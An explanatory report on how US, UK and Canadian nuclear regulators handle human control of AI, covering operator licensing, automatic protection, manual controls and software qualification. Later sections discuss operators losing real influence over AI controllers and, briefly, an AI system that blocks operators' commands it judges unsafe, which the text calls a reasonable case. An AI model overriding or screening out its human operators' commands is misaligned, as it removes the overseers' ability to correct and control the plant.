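# Human control of AI in nuclear facilities: what regulators require in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada

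## How nuclear facilities are controlled and regulated

A civil nuclear facility in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada runs under a licence from a national regulator: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) or the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC). The licence holder, or licensee (often called the dutyholder in UK documents), is responsible for safety. Most of the rules it must follow assume that people run the plant with the help of conventional automation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* describes decades of research on artificial intelligence (AI) in the industry, with equipment monitoring and fault diagnosis among the classic uses. Newer methods have extended AI to tasks that once seemed impractical, so it matters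 which decisions the existing rules reserve for people. That depends on how a plant works and which of its rules are binding.

### How operators run a power reactor

A power reactor splits atoms in its fuel to make heat. A coolant, usually water, carries the heat away to make steam, which drives a turbine and a generator. The chain reaction can speed up quickly if something disturbs it, and the fuel keeps giving off heat long after the reaction stops because the fission products keep decaying. A plant therefore has to control the pace of the reaction, remove heat and confine radioactive material. These are the fundamental safety functions of a power reactor in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles that ONR's inspectors use to judge whether a site is safe.

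A shift crew does this work from a control room, where it watches meters, alarm panels and screens, starts and stops equipment, and follows written procedures. ONR's draft also calls for a supplementary control location elsewhere on the site. In the US, everyone who operates a reactor's controls or supervises that work needs an individual licence, and NRC's *Operator Licensing* page reports about 3,600 active licensed operators at power reactors. Their training relies on the plant being predictable. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC, observes that operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their panels and readily notice when one malfunctions. They can also check one instrument against another. By contrast, many AI systems do not show how an input becomes an output.

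The crew makes some adjustments by hand, but automatic control systems hold temperature, pressure, water level and power close to their intended values. If one of these values passes a safe limit, a separate protection system shuts the reactor down (engineers call this a trip), in most designs by inserting neutron-absorbing rods into the core. It also starts emergency cooling if the plant needs it.

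The separation matters because the control system may have caused the fault. ONR classes ordinary control systems as "safety-related", meaning that they do an operational job that also benefits safety. Its draft asks licensees to show that these systems cannot harm the protection system and that their faults will not trigger it too often. For fast faults, protection should start without human action. Operators should be able to start a safety action, but the design should not let them cancel a correct one. Any account of "human control" therefore has to start from the fact that nuclear plants already give a simple, well-understood machine priority over operators in the seconds after a serious fault.

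### Automation, autonomy and AI systems

Regulators distinguish between these terms, although they overlap in ordinary speech. Automation performs a defined task by rules its designers fixed in advance. The standard example is the protection system, which trips the reactor when a measurement crosses a set limit. An engineer could have predicted years earlier when the system would act and what it would do.

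Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A controller would be autonomous if it worked out a new way to keep the core cool after a combination of pump and valve failures that its designers had never considered. CNSC, ONR and NRC add that an autonomous system governs itself to some degree and can compensate for failures without outside help.

An AI system contains components that learn from data to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. One example in the joint paper is a system that analyzes maintenance records from a reactor's turbine plant and decides which maintenance jobs the site could drop. Some learned models stay fixed once in service, while others keep changing as new data arrives, so their test results become outdated.

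The regulators' definitions of autonomy differ slightly. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, defines an autonomous system as one in which training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. In the later joint paper, a system can be autonomous without any AI. In both documents, AI can also have little autonomy. For example, an AI model may flag a worn bearing for an engineer to inspect, but the engineer still decides what to do. How much a system decides matters more for the rules on human control than whether it learned to do so, although learning makes its behaviour harder to prove.

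### Defence in depth and safety classification

Nuclear safety does not rest on any one system working. Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the next makes up for it. ONR describes five levels, following international practice, and a failing coolant pump shows how they fit together:

- At level 1, conservative design and good maintenance make the failure unlikely in the first place.
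- At level 2, alarms and control systems detect the abnormal condition and stop it from growing.
- At level 3, the protection system trips the reactor and backup cooling takes over.
- At level 4, further equipment and procedures limit the damage if events go beyond what the designers planned for.
- At level 5, emergency teams on and off the site reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material.

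Canada's regulator, the CNSC, applies the same idea to people as well as equipment. Its *REGDOC-3.5.3, Regulatory Fundamentals, Version 3* says that protection against a human or mechanical failure should, as far as practicable, not depend on a single level.

An AI error at one level can be harmful even when there are other levels behind it. In the turbine example, if the AI system cuts too much maintenance, the turbine may trip unnecessarily more often. Each turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip, and each reactor trip calls on the protection system. The error therefore puts strain on the protection system even though the AI system never touches the reactor. Software errors can also undermine independence. Spare copies of a component protect against random breakdowns, but a software error is present in every copy. The joint paper warns of such common-cause failures where several reactors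 use the same AI system.

Safety classification determines how much proof each piece of equipment needs. Under the method in ONR's draft, the licensee first ranks each safety function as category A, B or C, by the consequences if the function fails and the likelihood that the plant will need it. The licensee then classifies whatever delivers that function. Class 1 covers the principal means of fulfilling a category A function. Class 2 covers measures that contribute significantly to a category A function or are the principal means of fulfilling a category B function. Class 3 covers the rest. No single scheme is compulsory in Britain, and others are in use.

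Items in a high safety class must meet nuclear-specific design codes and need stronger supporting evidence. Where a safety function depends on a human action, the licensee classifies that action along with the equipment. The licensee classifies AI systems the same way, and CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest considering whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether anyone can check its output by other means. A person can provide that check only if they have time to do it.

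### Which rules bind

In each country, nuclear regulation has an act of the legislature at the top and a large body of technical documents at the bottom. These documents contain most of the detail about control rooms, software and staffing. Whether a licensee must follow them depends on the country.

**United States.** The NRC makes regulations under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. These fill much of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR); Part 50, for instance, governs the licensing of reactors. Each plant's licence adds its own conditions, including technical specifications that limit how the plant may operate. The NRC can also issue orders. According to a notice at the front of the NRC's AI plan, legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders.

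Regulatory guides are not on that list. They describe methods that NRC staff accept for meeting a regulation, and NRC's *Guidance Regarding Radiation Protection for New Reactors* states that compliance with them is not required. Most applicants still have good reason to follow them because, as the NRC notes, using a method the staff have already judged acceptable simplifies approval. A guide can also become part of a plant's licensing basis, the requirements and commitments on which its permission to operate rests. Legally binding obligations in that basis are harder to change than other commitments because, according to the NRC, a licensee generally needs the agency's prior approval to change them. A promise that an operator will confirm every recommendation from an AI system would therefore be harder to drop if it were in the licence rather than in a supporting document.

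**United Kingdom.** The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate certain nuclear installations without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which attaches a standard set of conditions to each site licence. Licence Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the facility is safe. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also requires every employer to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In practice, an employer must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly out of proportion to the risk the measure would remove. ONR expects the safety case to show that the licensee has met this standard.

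Neither law tells a licensee how to divide work between people and machines. The more detailed expectations are in the Safety Assessment Principles, which are mostly guidance to inspectors. The 2026 draft uses "must" for eight fundamental principles that closely follow the law, and "should" for nearly everything else. A licensee may take another approach if it can show an equivalent level of safety. The principles still have force in practice, because inspectors use them to judge whether a licensee has met its legal duties.

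The text is being revised. ONR (2026) ran the consultation on the draft from 27 July to 18 September, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December as the expected date for the final version. Until then, the 2014 edition remains the current version, and the draft shows what ONR proposes to change.

**Canada.** The Nuclear Safety and Control Act came into force in 2000 and created the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC). There are thirteen sets of regulations under the Act. Some prescribe exactly what a licensee must do, while others set a level of performance to reach. The Commission, an independent tribunal, may grant a licence only if it considers the applicant qualified and the applicant's provisions for safety, security and the environment adequate.

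Unlike American guides, a Canadian regulatory document, or REGDOC, can contain both requirements and guidance. CNSC's *Regulatory framework overview* explains that the requirements become mandatory once they are in a facility's licensing basis. In Canada that term covers the applicable laws, the licence and the documents it refers to directly, and the safety measures in the licence application and its supporting documents. MLT Aikins' *Canada's nuclear regulatory framework*, a law firm's summary, likewise explains that REGDOCs are not law but often become enforceable in this way. Guidance does not become mandatory in the same way, but licensees must consider it and should explain how any alternative still meets the requirement. Whether a REGDOC's requirements for operators or software bind a particular plant therefore depends on whether that plant's licensing basis includes them.

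| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main acts | Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear Installations Act 1965; Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Nuclear Safety and Control Act |
| Other binding layers | Regulations in 10 CFR; licences and technical specifications; orders | Regulations; site licence conditions | Regulations; licences; REGDOC requirements in the licensing basis |
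| Guidance | Regulatory guides | Safety Assessment Principles, in most cases | Guidance in REGDOCs |
| Room to depart from guidance | Another method that meets the regulation | Another approach with equivalent safety | An alternative that the licensee explains and supports |

### Facilities other than power reactors

Nuclear facilities include power stations, research reactors, plants that make or process fuel, radioactive waste stores, and old sites that crews are dismantling. The CNSC also regulates uranium mines and mills. The laws above apply to many of these places, but some rules about people apply only to certain kinds of facility. The NRC requires operator licences for the controls of power reactors and of research and test reactors. About 350 people hold these licences at research and test reactors. A waste store has no reactor controls, so the requirement does not apply there. In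 Canada, CNSC certification applies to positions named in the regulations or the facility's licence. ONR tells its inspectors that principles for power reactors may not suit a fuel plant or a research reactor.

CNSC, ONR and NRC consider work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. If an AI system took over this work, the risk of it damaging the containment might be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to workers, so removing the person from the task could be safer.

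### No single rule on human control of AI

The 2024 joint paper considers an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions, and states that no specific standards exist for such a system. The regulators would expect the licensee to gather the existing standards and rules for control rooms, software and classification, find the gaps, and deal with the remaining risk. The joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. The NRC's plan does not rule out machine control in principle. Its notional categories extend to an algorithm that operates a plant without human oversight, but the plan warns that higher autonomy may need greater scrutiny.

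As of September 2024, none of the three countries seems to have had a single rule that said a human must control AI. It is less certain that this is still true in October 2026. The regulators left room for new rules, and in its current draft ONR already mentions AI by name in one setting, the writing of safety cases, where it asks the owner to exercise appropriate oversight. That is much narrower than a general rule about who controls a plant.

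Without a specific rule on human control of AI, the requirement has to be pieced together from provisions written for other purposes, including those on operator licensing, automatic protection, software, staffing and plant changes. The provisions on responsibility for safety are among the firmer ones. ONR's draft places that responsibility on the holder of the site licence, who cannot delegate it, and CNSC says the licensee bears it at all times. A British or Canadian licensee therefore could not shift the blame for an accident onto its software. But a licensee can be responsible for a machine without having a person operate it, and whether a person must be at the controls depends on the rules about operators.

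## Who may work the controls

All three countries put qualified people in charge of a conventional reactor but choose them in different ways. In the United States, the NRC examines and licenses each person who works the controls. A British licensee appoints its own people, and ONR can bar someone it considers unfit. In Canada, the licensee trains candidates and the CNSC certifies them. These rules were written for human workers, so their effect on an AI system depends on fairly small points of wording.

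### Licensed operators in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as an individual who manipulates the controls of a nuclear facility, and section 107 directs the NRC to license operators. For reactors, the *Definitions* for Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as of July 2026, limit "controls" to equipment that "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor" when someone works it. Reactivity describes whether the chain reaction is growing, holding steady or dying away. The drives that move the control rods therefore count as controls, but a turbine valve does not, because it changes the reactor's power only indirectly. In a pressurised water reactor, where high pressure keeps the coolant liquid, opening the valve draws more heat out of the coolant. This makes the water cooler and denser, which usually speeds up the reaction.

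Section 50.54 attaches conditions to every power reactor licence. Under paragraph (i), in the text on the NRC's website in 2009, a licensee may not let "anyone who is not a licensed operator or senior operator" manipulate the controls. Under paragraph (j), someone without a licence may work equipment like the turbine valve, but only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator present at the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating, and paragraph (l) requires the licensee to make senior operators responsible for directing the other licensed operators.

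Paragraph (m) sets the minimum crew. Its staffing table depends on how many reactors a site has, how many are running and whether they share a control room:

| Situation | Senior operators per shift | Operators per shift |
|---|---|---|
| One-unit site, reactor shut down | 1 | 1 |
| One-unit site, reactor running | 2 | 2 |
| Two-unit site, both running, one control room | 2 | 3 |
| Two-unit site, both running, two control rooms | 3 | 4 |

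A senior operator must also be in the control room whenever a unit is running. An AI system cannot fill any of these positions, because only individuals can hold the licences. A plant that automated much of its control-room work could at least ask for a smaller crew, since NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* covers licensees that want an exemption from the minimum in paragraph (m).

### What an operator has to prove

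*Operators' Licenses*, Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how a person gets and keeps a licence. An applicant must have made at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power, either on the plant or on a simulator that reproduces it. The written examination draws on 14 topics, from reactor theory to emergency procedures. The examination for senior operators covers seven more, including the limits in the plant's licence and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. Applicants also take an operating test, which consists of a walk through the plant and a session on a simulator or, with approval, on the plant itself. They must read instruments, respond to alarms, operate the controls in normal and emergency conditions, and work as part of a control-room team. Power plant staff may write these examinations, but the NRC must approve them.

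A physician examines each operator every two years. The licence covers only the controls it names at one facility and cannot be transferred. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the employer. To stay active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Someone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before returning to the job. Operators also follow a continuing requalification programme that includes an annual operating test. The NRC is rewriting Part 55, and *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) gave 22 April 2026 as the estimated date for a proposed rule.

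Part 55 lets some individuals work the controls without a licence, but only for training or for moving fuel in and out of the reactor vessel. A trainee, for example, may do so "under the direction and in the presence of" a licensed operator. Because the exemption covers only individuals, extending it to AI software supervised in the same way would require a change in the regulation.

### Breaking the licence in an emergency

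Following the licence can sometimes be dangerous, so section 50.54(x) lets a licensee take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification. The action must be immediately necessary to protect the public, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve the action before anyone takes it. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may give the approval instead. Part 53, the NRC's new and voluntary licensing route for commercial reactors, has nearly the same test, set out in *Facility licensee requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

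This is probably the clearest example in the American rules of a decision reserved for a human. Suppose an AI system calculates that the core will stay cool only if a pump runs beyond a limit in the technical specifications. The system may recommend running the pump beyond that limit, but a senior operator must approve it first. An automatic reactor trip needs no such approval because it is within the licence.

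The rule is less clear about what the senior operator's judgement must be based on. An operator with a minute to decide may see only the alternatives on the AI system's screen. Whether a safer option is "immediately apparent" would then depend on what the software displayed.

### Appointed people in the United Kingdom

Britain has no counterpart to the individual NRC licence. Instead, the standard site licence requires the licensee to find, train and appoint competent people. Licence Condition 10 requires suitable training for everyone on site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety. Condition 12, headed "Duly authorised and other suitably qualified and experienced persons" in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to perform duties that may affect safety.

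The duly authorised person is the closest British equivalent of a licensed operator. According to ONR's guide to Condition 26, licensees appoint these people to control and supervise operations, generally those that matter most for safety. ONR has two checks on these appointments. Once it has approved a licensee's arrangements, the licensee cannot change them without ONR's approval. Under Condition 12(5), the licensee must also ensure that a duly authorised person stops acting in that role if ONR considers the person unfit and notifies the licensee.

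Condition 26 is the most important of these provisions for AI. It forbids any operation that may affect safety unless suitably qualified and experienced people, appointed for that purpose, control and supervise it. "Operations" includes maintenance and testing as well as running the reactor. An older edition of ONR's guide describes the condition's purpose as keeping the licensee responsible for, and in control of, daily activities that may affect nuclear safety. The guide treats control and supervision as separate expectations, and qualified people must provide both. The licensee decides how to organise this. The standard licence contains no staffing table, and Condition 36 requires adequate human resources without specifying a number.

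Two more conditions govern what these people may do. Condition 23 requires the licensee to stay within the plant's operating rules at all times. These are the limits, identified in the safety case, that keep the plant safe. According to ONR, the licensee must also act when an appointed person is concerned about the safety of the facility or one of its operations. Condition 24 requires written operating instructions for operations that may affect safety. This requirement is hard to meet for a system that works out its own sequence of actions, since nobody can write the sequence down beforehand. A licensee could probably write instructions for supervising the system instead, such as when to switch it on, which readings to watch and when to take over. ONR's acceptance of them might well depend on how tightly the operating rules confined the system.

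### Certified people in Canada

Canada is closer to the United States in that its regulator, the CNSC, certifies individuals for particular positions under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act. At a power plant, these include reactor operators and shift supervisors. REGDOC-2.2.3, *Personnel Certification*, covers their qualifications, training and examination. The licensee trains its candidates, tests them on paper and on a simulator, and then applies to the CNSC to certify them. A certification lasts five years, after which the licensee has to apply for renewal.

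In Canada, each licensee works out its own minimum crew size, whereas the United States sets minimums in a table. The General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations require enough qualified workers to carry out the licensed activity safely, and REGDOC-2.2.5, *Minimum Staff Complement*, explains how a licensee should work out that number. The licensee has to analyse the events that would demand the most from its staff, identify the tasks and the time available for each, and then test in exercises whether the proposed crew can cope. The result is the minimum number of qualified workers who must be present at all times to run the facility and respond to an emergency.

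AI could change this number even if the rule stayed the same. If a diagnostic system saved a crew ten minutes of work in the worst accident, the licensee might argue that the crew could be one person smaller. But the smaller crew would be adequate only if the AI system worked during that accident, so the licensee would have to justify the system as something safety depends on rather than as a convenience.

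### An AI system that adjusts reactor power

Suppose an AI system moves the control rods to keep a reactor between 95% and 100% of full power. A qualified operator watches from the panel and can switch the system off, but touches nothing for the whole shift. Who is manipulating the controls?

The American rules do not settle whether an AI system may work the controls. Section 50.54(i) forbids a licensee to let "anyone" without an operator's licence manipulate them. If "anyone" includes software, a licensee that lets an AI system manipulate the controls breaks the rule, because software cannot hold a licence. But "anyone" normally means a person, and Part 55 applies to individuals. This reading would also prohibit the automatic rod control built into many American pressurised water reactors that the NRC licensed, which moves the rods so that the coolant temperature matches the load on the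 turbine.

But if "manipulating" controls is by definition something only a person can do, section 50.54(i) puts no limit on what a machine may do with them. It seems more sensible to say that the operator manipulates the controls by choosing a power level and turning on the system that maintains it. This reading works well for conventional automation, because the operator knows in advance what the system will do, but less well if an AI system chooses the power level itself.

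The nearest precedent is load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output to match demand. Part 53's definition requires "externally originated instructions or signals", for example from the grid operator. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, states that section 50.54 does not currently allow load following. *Subpart F* (2021), an early NRC staff draft of part of the new rules, gives the same interpretation of the section.

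The NRC probably accepts automatic rod control but not load following driven by a grid signal because of paragraph (j), on equipment that affects power indirectly. A grid signal could change the reactor's power without an operator's knowledge and consent. A crew can still reduce power after a telephone call from the grid company, because the crew decides whether to make the change. If this explanation is right, who decides to change the power matters more than what physically moves the rods. An AI system that holds a level chosen by the operator would resemble automatic rod control. One that picked its own level between 95% and 100% would be closer to load following, and a plant licensed under Part 50 might need an exemption to use it.

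Part 53 takes a more permissive approach. It allows load following if at least one of the following can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation or that the state of the equipment rules out:

- an automatic protection system, with limits stricter than those it normally uses to protect the reactor
- an automated control system
- an operator of the appropriate grade.

Any one of these is enough, so a machine alone may have the ability to refuse. Part 53 normally allows people to work equipment that indirectly affects power only while an operator monitors the plant, but it lifts even this requirement during load following. The 2021 draft would have accepted any automatic protection system, and the requirement for stricter limits was added later.

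In the draft, the staff fitted load following into the rules on operators by treating it as an "indirect" change in power rather than a direct manipulation of the controls. They did not want to imply that a grid operator would be carrying out reactivity manipulations. NRC warned that the draft was not an official agency position, but the final rule has the same structure. It makes load following an exception to the paragraph on other equipment and keeps the paragraph that limits who may manipulate controls.

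For AI, this suggests that requesting a change in power does not make the requester an operator, and that automation may carry out the change. But Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes the load-following provisions as exclusive to Part 53, so they do not apply to a conventional plant under Part 50. They also cover only instructions from outside the plant, so an AI system inside the plant that changed power to reduce wear on the fuel would not be load following.

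An AI system at the grid company, however, would seem to qualify, because the definition does not require a human to send the instructions. A Part 53 plant could apparently follow minute-by-minute demands from an AI dispatcher with no person approving each change, as long as something at the plant, possibly another AI system, could refuse them. Part 53 defines automation as a device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function or task, which covers both a thermostat and a learned controller. An AI system at the plant would still have to meet the separate requirements for software and equipment.

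An informal answer from NRC staff would not settle the matter. For Part 55, which has the same definition of reactor controls, only a written interpretation by the General Counsel binds the Commission, unless the Commission has specifically authorised another in writing. In response to an executive order, NRC (2025) added expiry dates to certain regulations, including this rule on interpretations, which ends on 8 January 2027 unless the agency extends it.

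In Britain, the answer depends on supervision. It is more natural to treat the AI system as part of the plant and ask whether qualified people control and supervise the operation, as Condition 26 requires, than to read Condition 12 literally. A literal reading might forbid any machine from performing a duty that affects safety, which would rule out ordinary automatic control as well. In the example, the duly authorised person would have to understand what the system was doing and be able to intervene in time. If the person could only watch a display, the licensee would have trouble showing that anyone was in control. The British condition therefore seems to address the real issue more directly than the American definition of controls, although it leaves more to the judgement of inspectors.

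Canada has used a version of this arrangement for decades. Its CANDU power reactors use digital computers to regulate power automatically, partly by changing the amount of water in compartments inside the core. The computers are not certified as operators, so a certified person monitors them and remains responsible for the unit. The same approach could allow an AI system, with the certified person still in charge. But the CANDU computers follow rules that engineers fixed in advance, and operators learn those rules during training. The precedent therefore supports automatic adjustment of power more strongly than it supports a controller whose decisions the operator cannot predict.

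### Whether the operator has real influence

All of these rules identify a responsible person, but that person may not have much influence over what an AI system does. If the system in the example made one small adjustment every five seconds, it would make 8,640 in a 12-hour shift. Nobody could meaningfully consent to each one. In practice, the operator would consent once, by leaving the system on, and section 50.54(k) would be satisfied as long as a licensed operator stayed at the controls.

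The American rule on active status has a similar weakness. Under Part 55, operators remain active by working enough shifts in a licensed position where they carry out and are responsible for the duties, however rarely they move a control. An operator could apparently watch an AI system run the reactor for a whole quarter and remain active. The annual operating test offers some protection because operators must show they can work the controls. But they take the test expecting trouble, which is easier than noticing a subtle error after months without one. People also tend to trust automation that is usually right, a problem known as automation bias.

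The examination requires operators to know the failure modes of control and safety systems, along with their automatic and manual features. Engineers can list the important failures of a conventional controller and teach them to operators, but a list for a learned model may omit failures that nobody has found. Part 55 also requires the simulator to reproduce the plant's expected response, so the simulator would presumably have to include any AI system that controlled power. After each significant update to the plant's model, crews might be practising with an outdated version.

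An operator does not have to approve every movement of the control rods. Conventional control systems already make such adjustments, and the protection system can act before a person has understood the fault. People influence a control system mostly by setting its limits, deciding when to use it and being able to stop it. If an AI system can change reactor power only within a narrow band, and a separate protection system will trip the reactor if something goes wrong, the operator's lack of influence over each adjustment may not matter much for safety.

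Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino (2025) note in *Human-System Interaction in NRC's Risk-Informed Framework for Advanced Reactors* that people often stay involved in a function after designers assign it to automation. They may still have to act as a backup or deal with equipment in the wrong position, and they may make things worse by intervening when they should not. These are the presenters' own views rather than the NRC's, and they concern new designs, including plants where "generally licensed" operators could replace individually licensed ones. The point about backup seems to apply to conventional control rooms too, because a person who takes over only when the AI system fails gets the hardest cases with little recent practice.

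More capable AI would make this worse in one respect. If the system were right far more often than the crew, most decisions to overrule it would be mistakes. A licensee would have good reason to discourage operators from intervening, perhaps by asking them to justify each refusal afterwards. The operator would still hold a licence, sit at the controls and have the authority to switch the system off, and the plant would still comply with the crew table and the medical rules, even though operators were being discouraged from using that authority.

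The UK conditions offer somewhat more protection here, because the licensee must act when an appointed person has a concern about safety, even if that person has not proved the machine wrong. In the United States, the NRC could strengthen the operator's position without rewriting Part 55, which lets it impose additional requirements on operators by order when it considers them necessary to protect health or minimise danger. For example, it could require crews to practise regularly on a simulator in which the AI system gives plausible but wrong instructions.

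## What must be automatic, what must stay manual, and what proof software needs

The rules on operators matter only where a person has time to act. In the first minutes of a serious fault there often isn't enough time, so all three countries expect protection to start automatically. They also expect people to be able to start it manually. Neither expectation mentions AI. The bigger obstacle to giving an AI system this job is a separate set of rules on the evidence needed to support safety software.

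### Safety actions that cannot wait for a person

American reactors follow the General Design Criteria, a list of basic design requirements in Appendix A to Part 50. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, added them to the regulations in a notice titled *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Criterion 20 requires a protection system that automatically starts the necessary equipment, including the systems that control reactivity, to keep the fuel within its design limits during foreseeable disturbances. The protection system must also sense accident conditions and start the equipment that deals with them. The NRC's guidance for reviewing designs describes the reactor trip system in similar terms. Criterion 20 doesn't specify how quickly the protection system must act, and designers work out the necessary speed from their analysis of each accident.

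Under ONR's current Safety Assessment Principles (2014 edition), the safety system should start automatically and then work without human help for fast faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. For slower faults, the safety case can rely on operators, provided the licensee shows they have enough time.

Canada's REGDOC-2.5.2, on reactor design, takes a similar approach. The 2014 edition allowed a design to rely on an operator in the main control room only if there were at least 30 minutes between a clear indication that action was needed and the time it had to be taken. For action elsewhere in the plant, the minimum was one hour. The CNSC has since reissued the document as *Design of Reactor Facilities*, so the figures that apply to a plant depend on the edition in its licensing basis.

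These times are deliberately cautious. A crew can trip a reactor within seconds of deciding to, but the safety case must not rely on the crew making the right decision under pressure. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because they misjudged how much water was in the reactor. Part of the core melted. ONR's expectation that operators be unable to cancel a correct safety action addresses this kind of mistake.

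The time limits also restrict what an AI adviser could achieve. Suppose a fault needs a response within ten minutes and crews usually take twelve to diagnose it. An AI system that cut the diagnosis to two minutes would give the crew time to spare, but a British or Canadian licensee would normally still need an automatic system for that fault, because ten minutes is well below 30. For slower faults, the Canadian rule counts the 30 minutes from the indication, so if an AI system supplied the indication, the operator's time would depend on the AI system detecting the fault.

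Criterion 20 does not require the automatic logic to be simple or to follow rules that engineers fixed in advance. A learned model that tripped the reactor would seem to satisfy the word "automatically" as well as a pressure switch does. To use one, a licensee would have to prove that the model works.

### What operators must still be able to do

Criterion 19 requires a control room from which people can run the plant safely in normal conditions and keep it safe in an accident. It also requires equipment outside the control room that can shut the reactor down promptly, in case the crew has to leave.

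The more detailed American rule on manual control comes from IEEE 603, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. According to the NRC, section 50.55a(h) incorporates the 1991 edition by reference, which gives the standard the force of regulation. The standard requires the control room to have manual controls for starting every protective action that the plant starts automatically. Starting an action manually must take few steps and depend on as little equipment as practicable. Once a protective action has begun, it must run to completion, and only a deliberate act by an operator may return the system to normal.

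A 1983 event at the Salem plant in New Jersey shows the value of a separate manual route. In February of that year the protection system signalled a trip, but the circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control-rod drives stayed closed. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. The manual switch worked because it also operated a second release mechanism in the breakers that the automatic signal did not use. The operator's noticing the failure and the different wiring were equally important.

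Under ONR's principles, operators should likewise be able to start safety actions. Canada's REGDOC-2.5.2 requires a main control room and a separate secondary one, from which staff can shut the plant down and keep it safe if they can no longer use the main one.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic protection | Criterion 20, with no fixed time | Faults that need a response within about 30 minutes | Actions for which operators would not have the minimum time |
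| Minimum time for operators | Set by analysis of the accident | About 30 minutes | 30 minutes in the main control room, one hour elsewhere (2014 edition) |
| Manual side | Control room and outside shutdown equipment; manual start of each automatic protective action | Operators can start a safety action but not cancel a correct one | Main and secondary control rooms |

An AI assistant that sent the command to trip the reactor when an operator typed a request could hardly serve as the manual control that IEEE 603 requires, because the command would depend on a great deal of software. The plant would still need a switch that bypassed the assistant.

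The same reasoning applies to an AI system that screened operators' commands and blocked the ones it judged unsafe. Under IEEE 603, it could at most screen commands that stop or weaken protection, because otherwise it might block a necessary command to start cooling. The standard makes no exception for a machine with better judgement than the crew. There is still a reasonable case for such a system, since it might have kept the cooling pumps at full flow at Three Mile Island, and that case would get stronger as AI became more capable and crews made most of the remaining mistakes.

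### How regulators judge safety software

Nuclear software standards largely cover how software is developed. In the United States, IEEE 7-4.3.2 extends IEEE 603 to computers in safety systems. It covers the development process, checks by people independent of the developers, version control, and development tools. The 2023 revision of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.152 endorses the standard's 2016 edition, with some exceptions, as a way to meet the regulations. In the guide's 2011 revision, the NRC did not accept numerical reliability goals as the sole means of showing that a safety computer is reliable, so a convincing failure rate for an AI system would not have been enough on its own.

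IEC 60880, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers software for category A functions, those most important to safety. Its companion, IEC 62138, covers categories B and C. IEC 60880 favours simple programs with predictable timing and memory use, in which a reviewer can trace the written requirements to the code and then to the tests.

In Britain, the licensee must argue its case in two separate ways. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, describes both. "Production excellence" means showing good practice at every stage, from the first specification to the finished system. "Independent confidence building measures" are a thorough assessment of the finished system by people who did not build it. The second argument is required because it may reveal problems that the first did not.

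In Canada, CSA N290.14 covers the qualification of digital hardware and software for nuclear instrumentation and control, including products that a supplier originally developed for other purposes. That could matter for AI, because a licensee is more likely to buy or adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch.

An early Canadian case also shows how demanding this proof can be. Computers provide the trip logic for both shutdown systems at the Darlington plant in Ontario, and around 1990 the Canadian regulator held up the plant's licence over doubts about the software. To resolve these doubts, engineers wrote tables of the required output for each input condition, derived a second set from the code, and compared the two.

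To guard against common-cause failure, regulators also expect some protection that works differently. Section 50.62, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, covers foreseeable disturbances in which the reactor fails to trip. It requires every pressurised water reactor to have equipment, separate from the trip system and of a different kind, that automatically starts an emergency supply of water to the steam generators. For digital protection systems, the NRC asks applicants to find out whether a shared software fault could disable a safety function and, if so, to provide a different means of performing it. NRC policy also calls for independent displays and manual controls in the control room for critical safety functions, although since 2023 applicants have had more room to justify alternatives.

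Two copies of one AI model would provide no such diversity. Two different models trained on the same data might provide less than expected, because neither would have been trained on accidents missing from that data. Pairing a learned model with a conventional trip that uses different measurements would be more convincing than pairing it with a second learned model.

### Why a learned model is hard to qualify

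For a conventional reactor trip, engineers can write a rule that the system must act whenever coolant pressure falls below a certain value. A reviewer can then tell whether the output is right for any input. Nobody can write such a rule for a model that reads several hundred plant signals and trips the reactor when it detects the early stages of a coolant leak. As Adelard points out, if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. In practice the training data becomes the specification, which may differ from what the designers intended.

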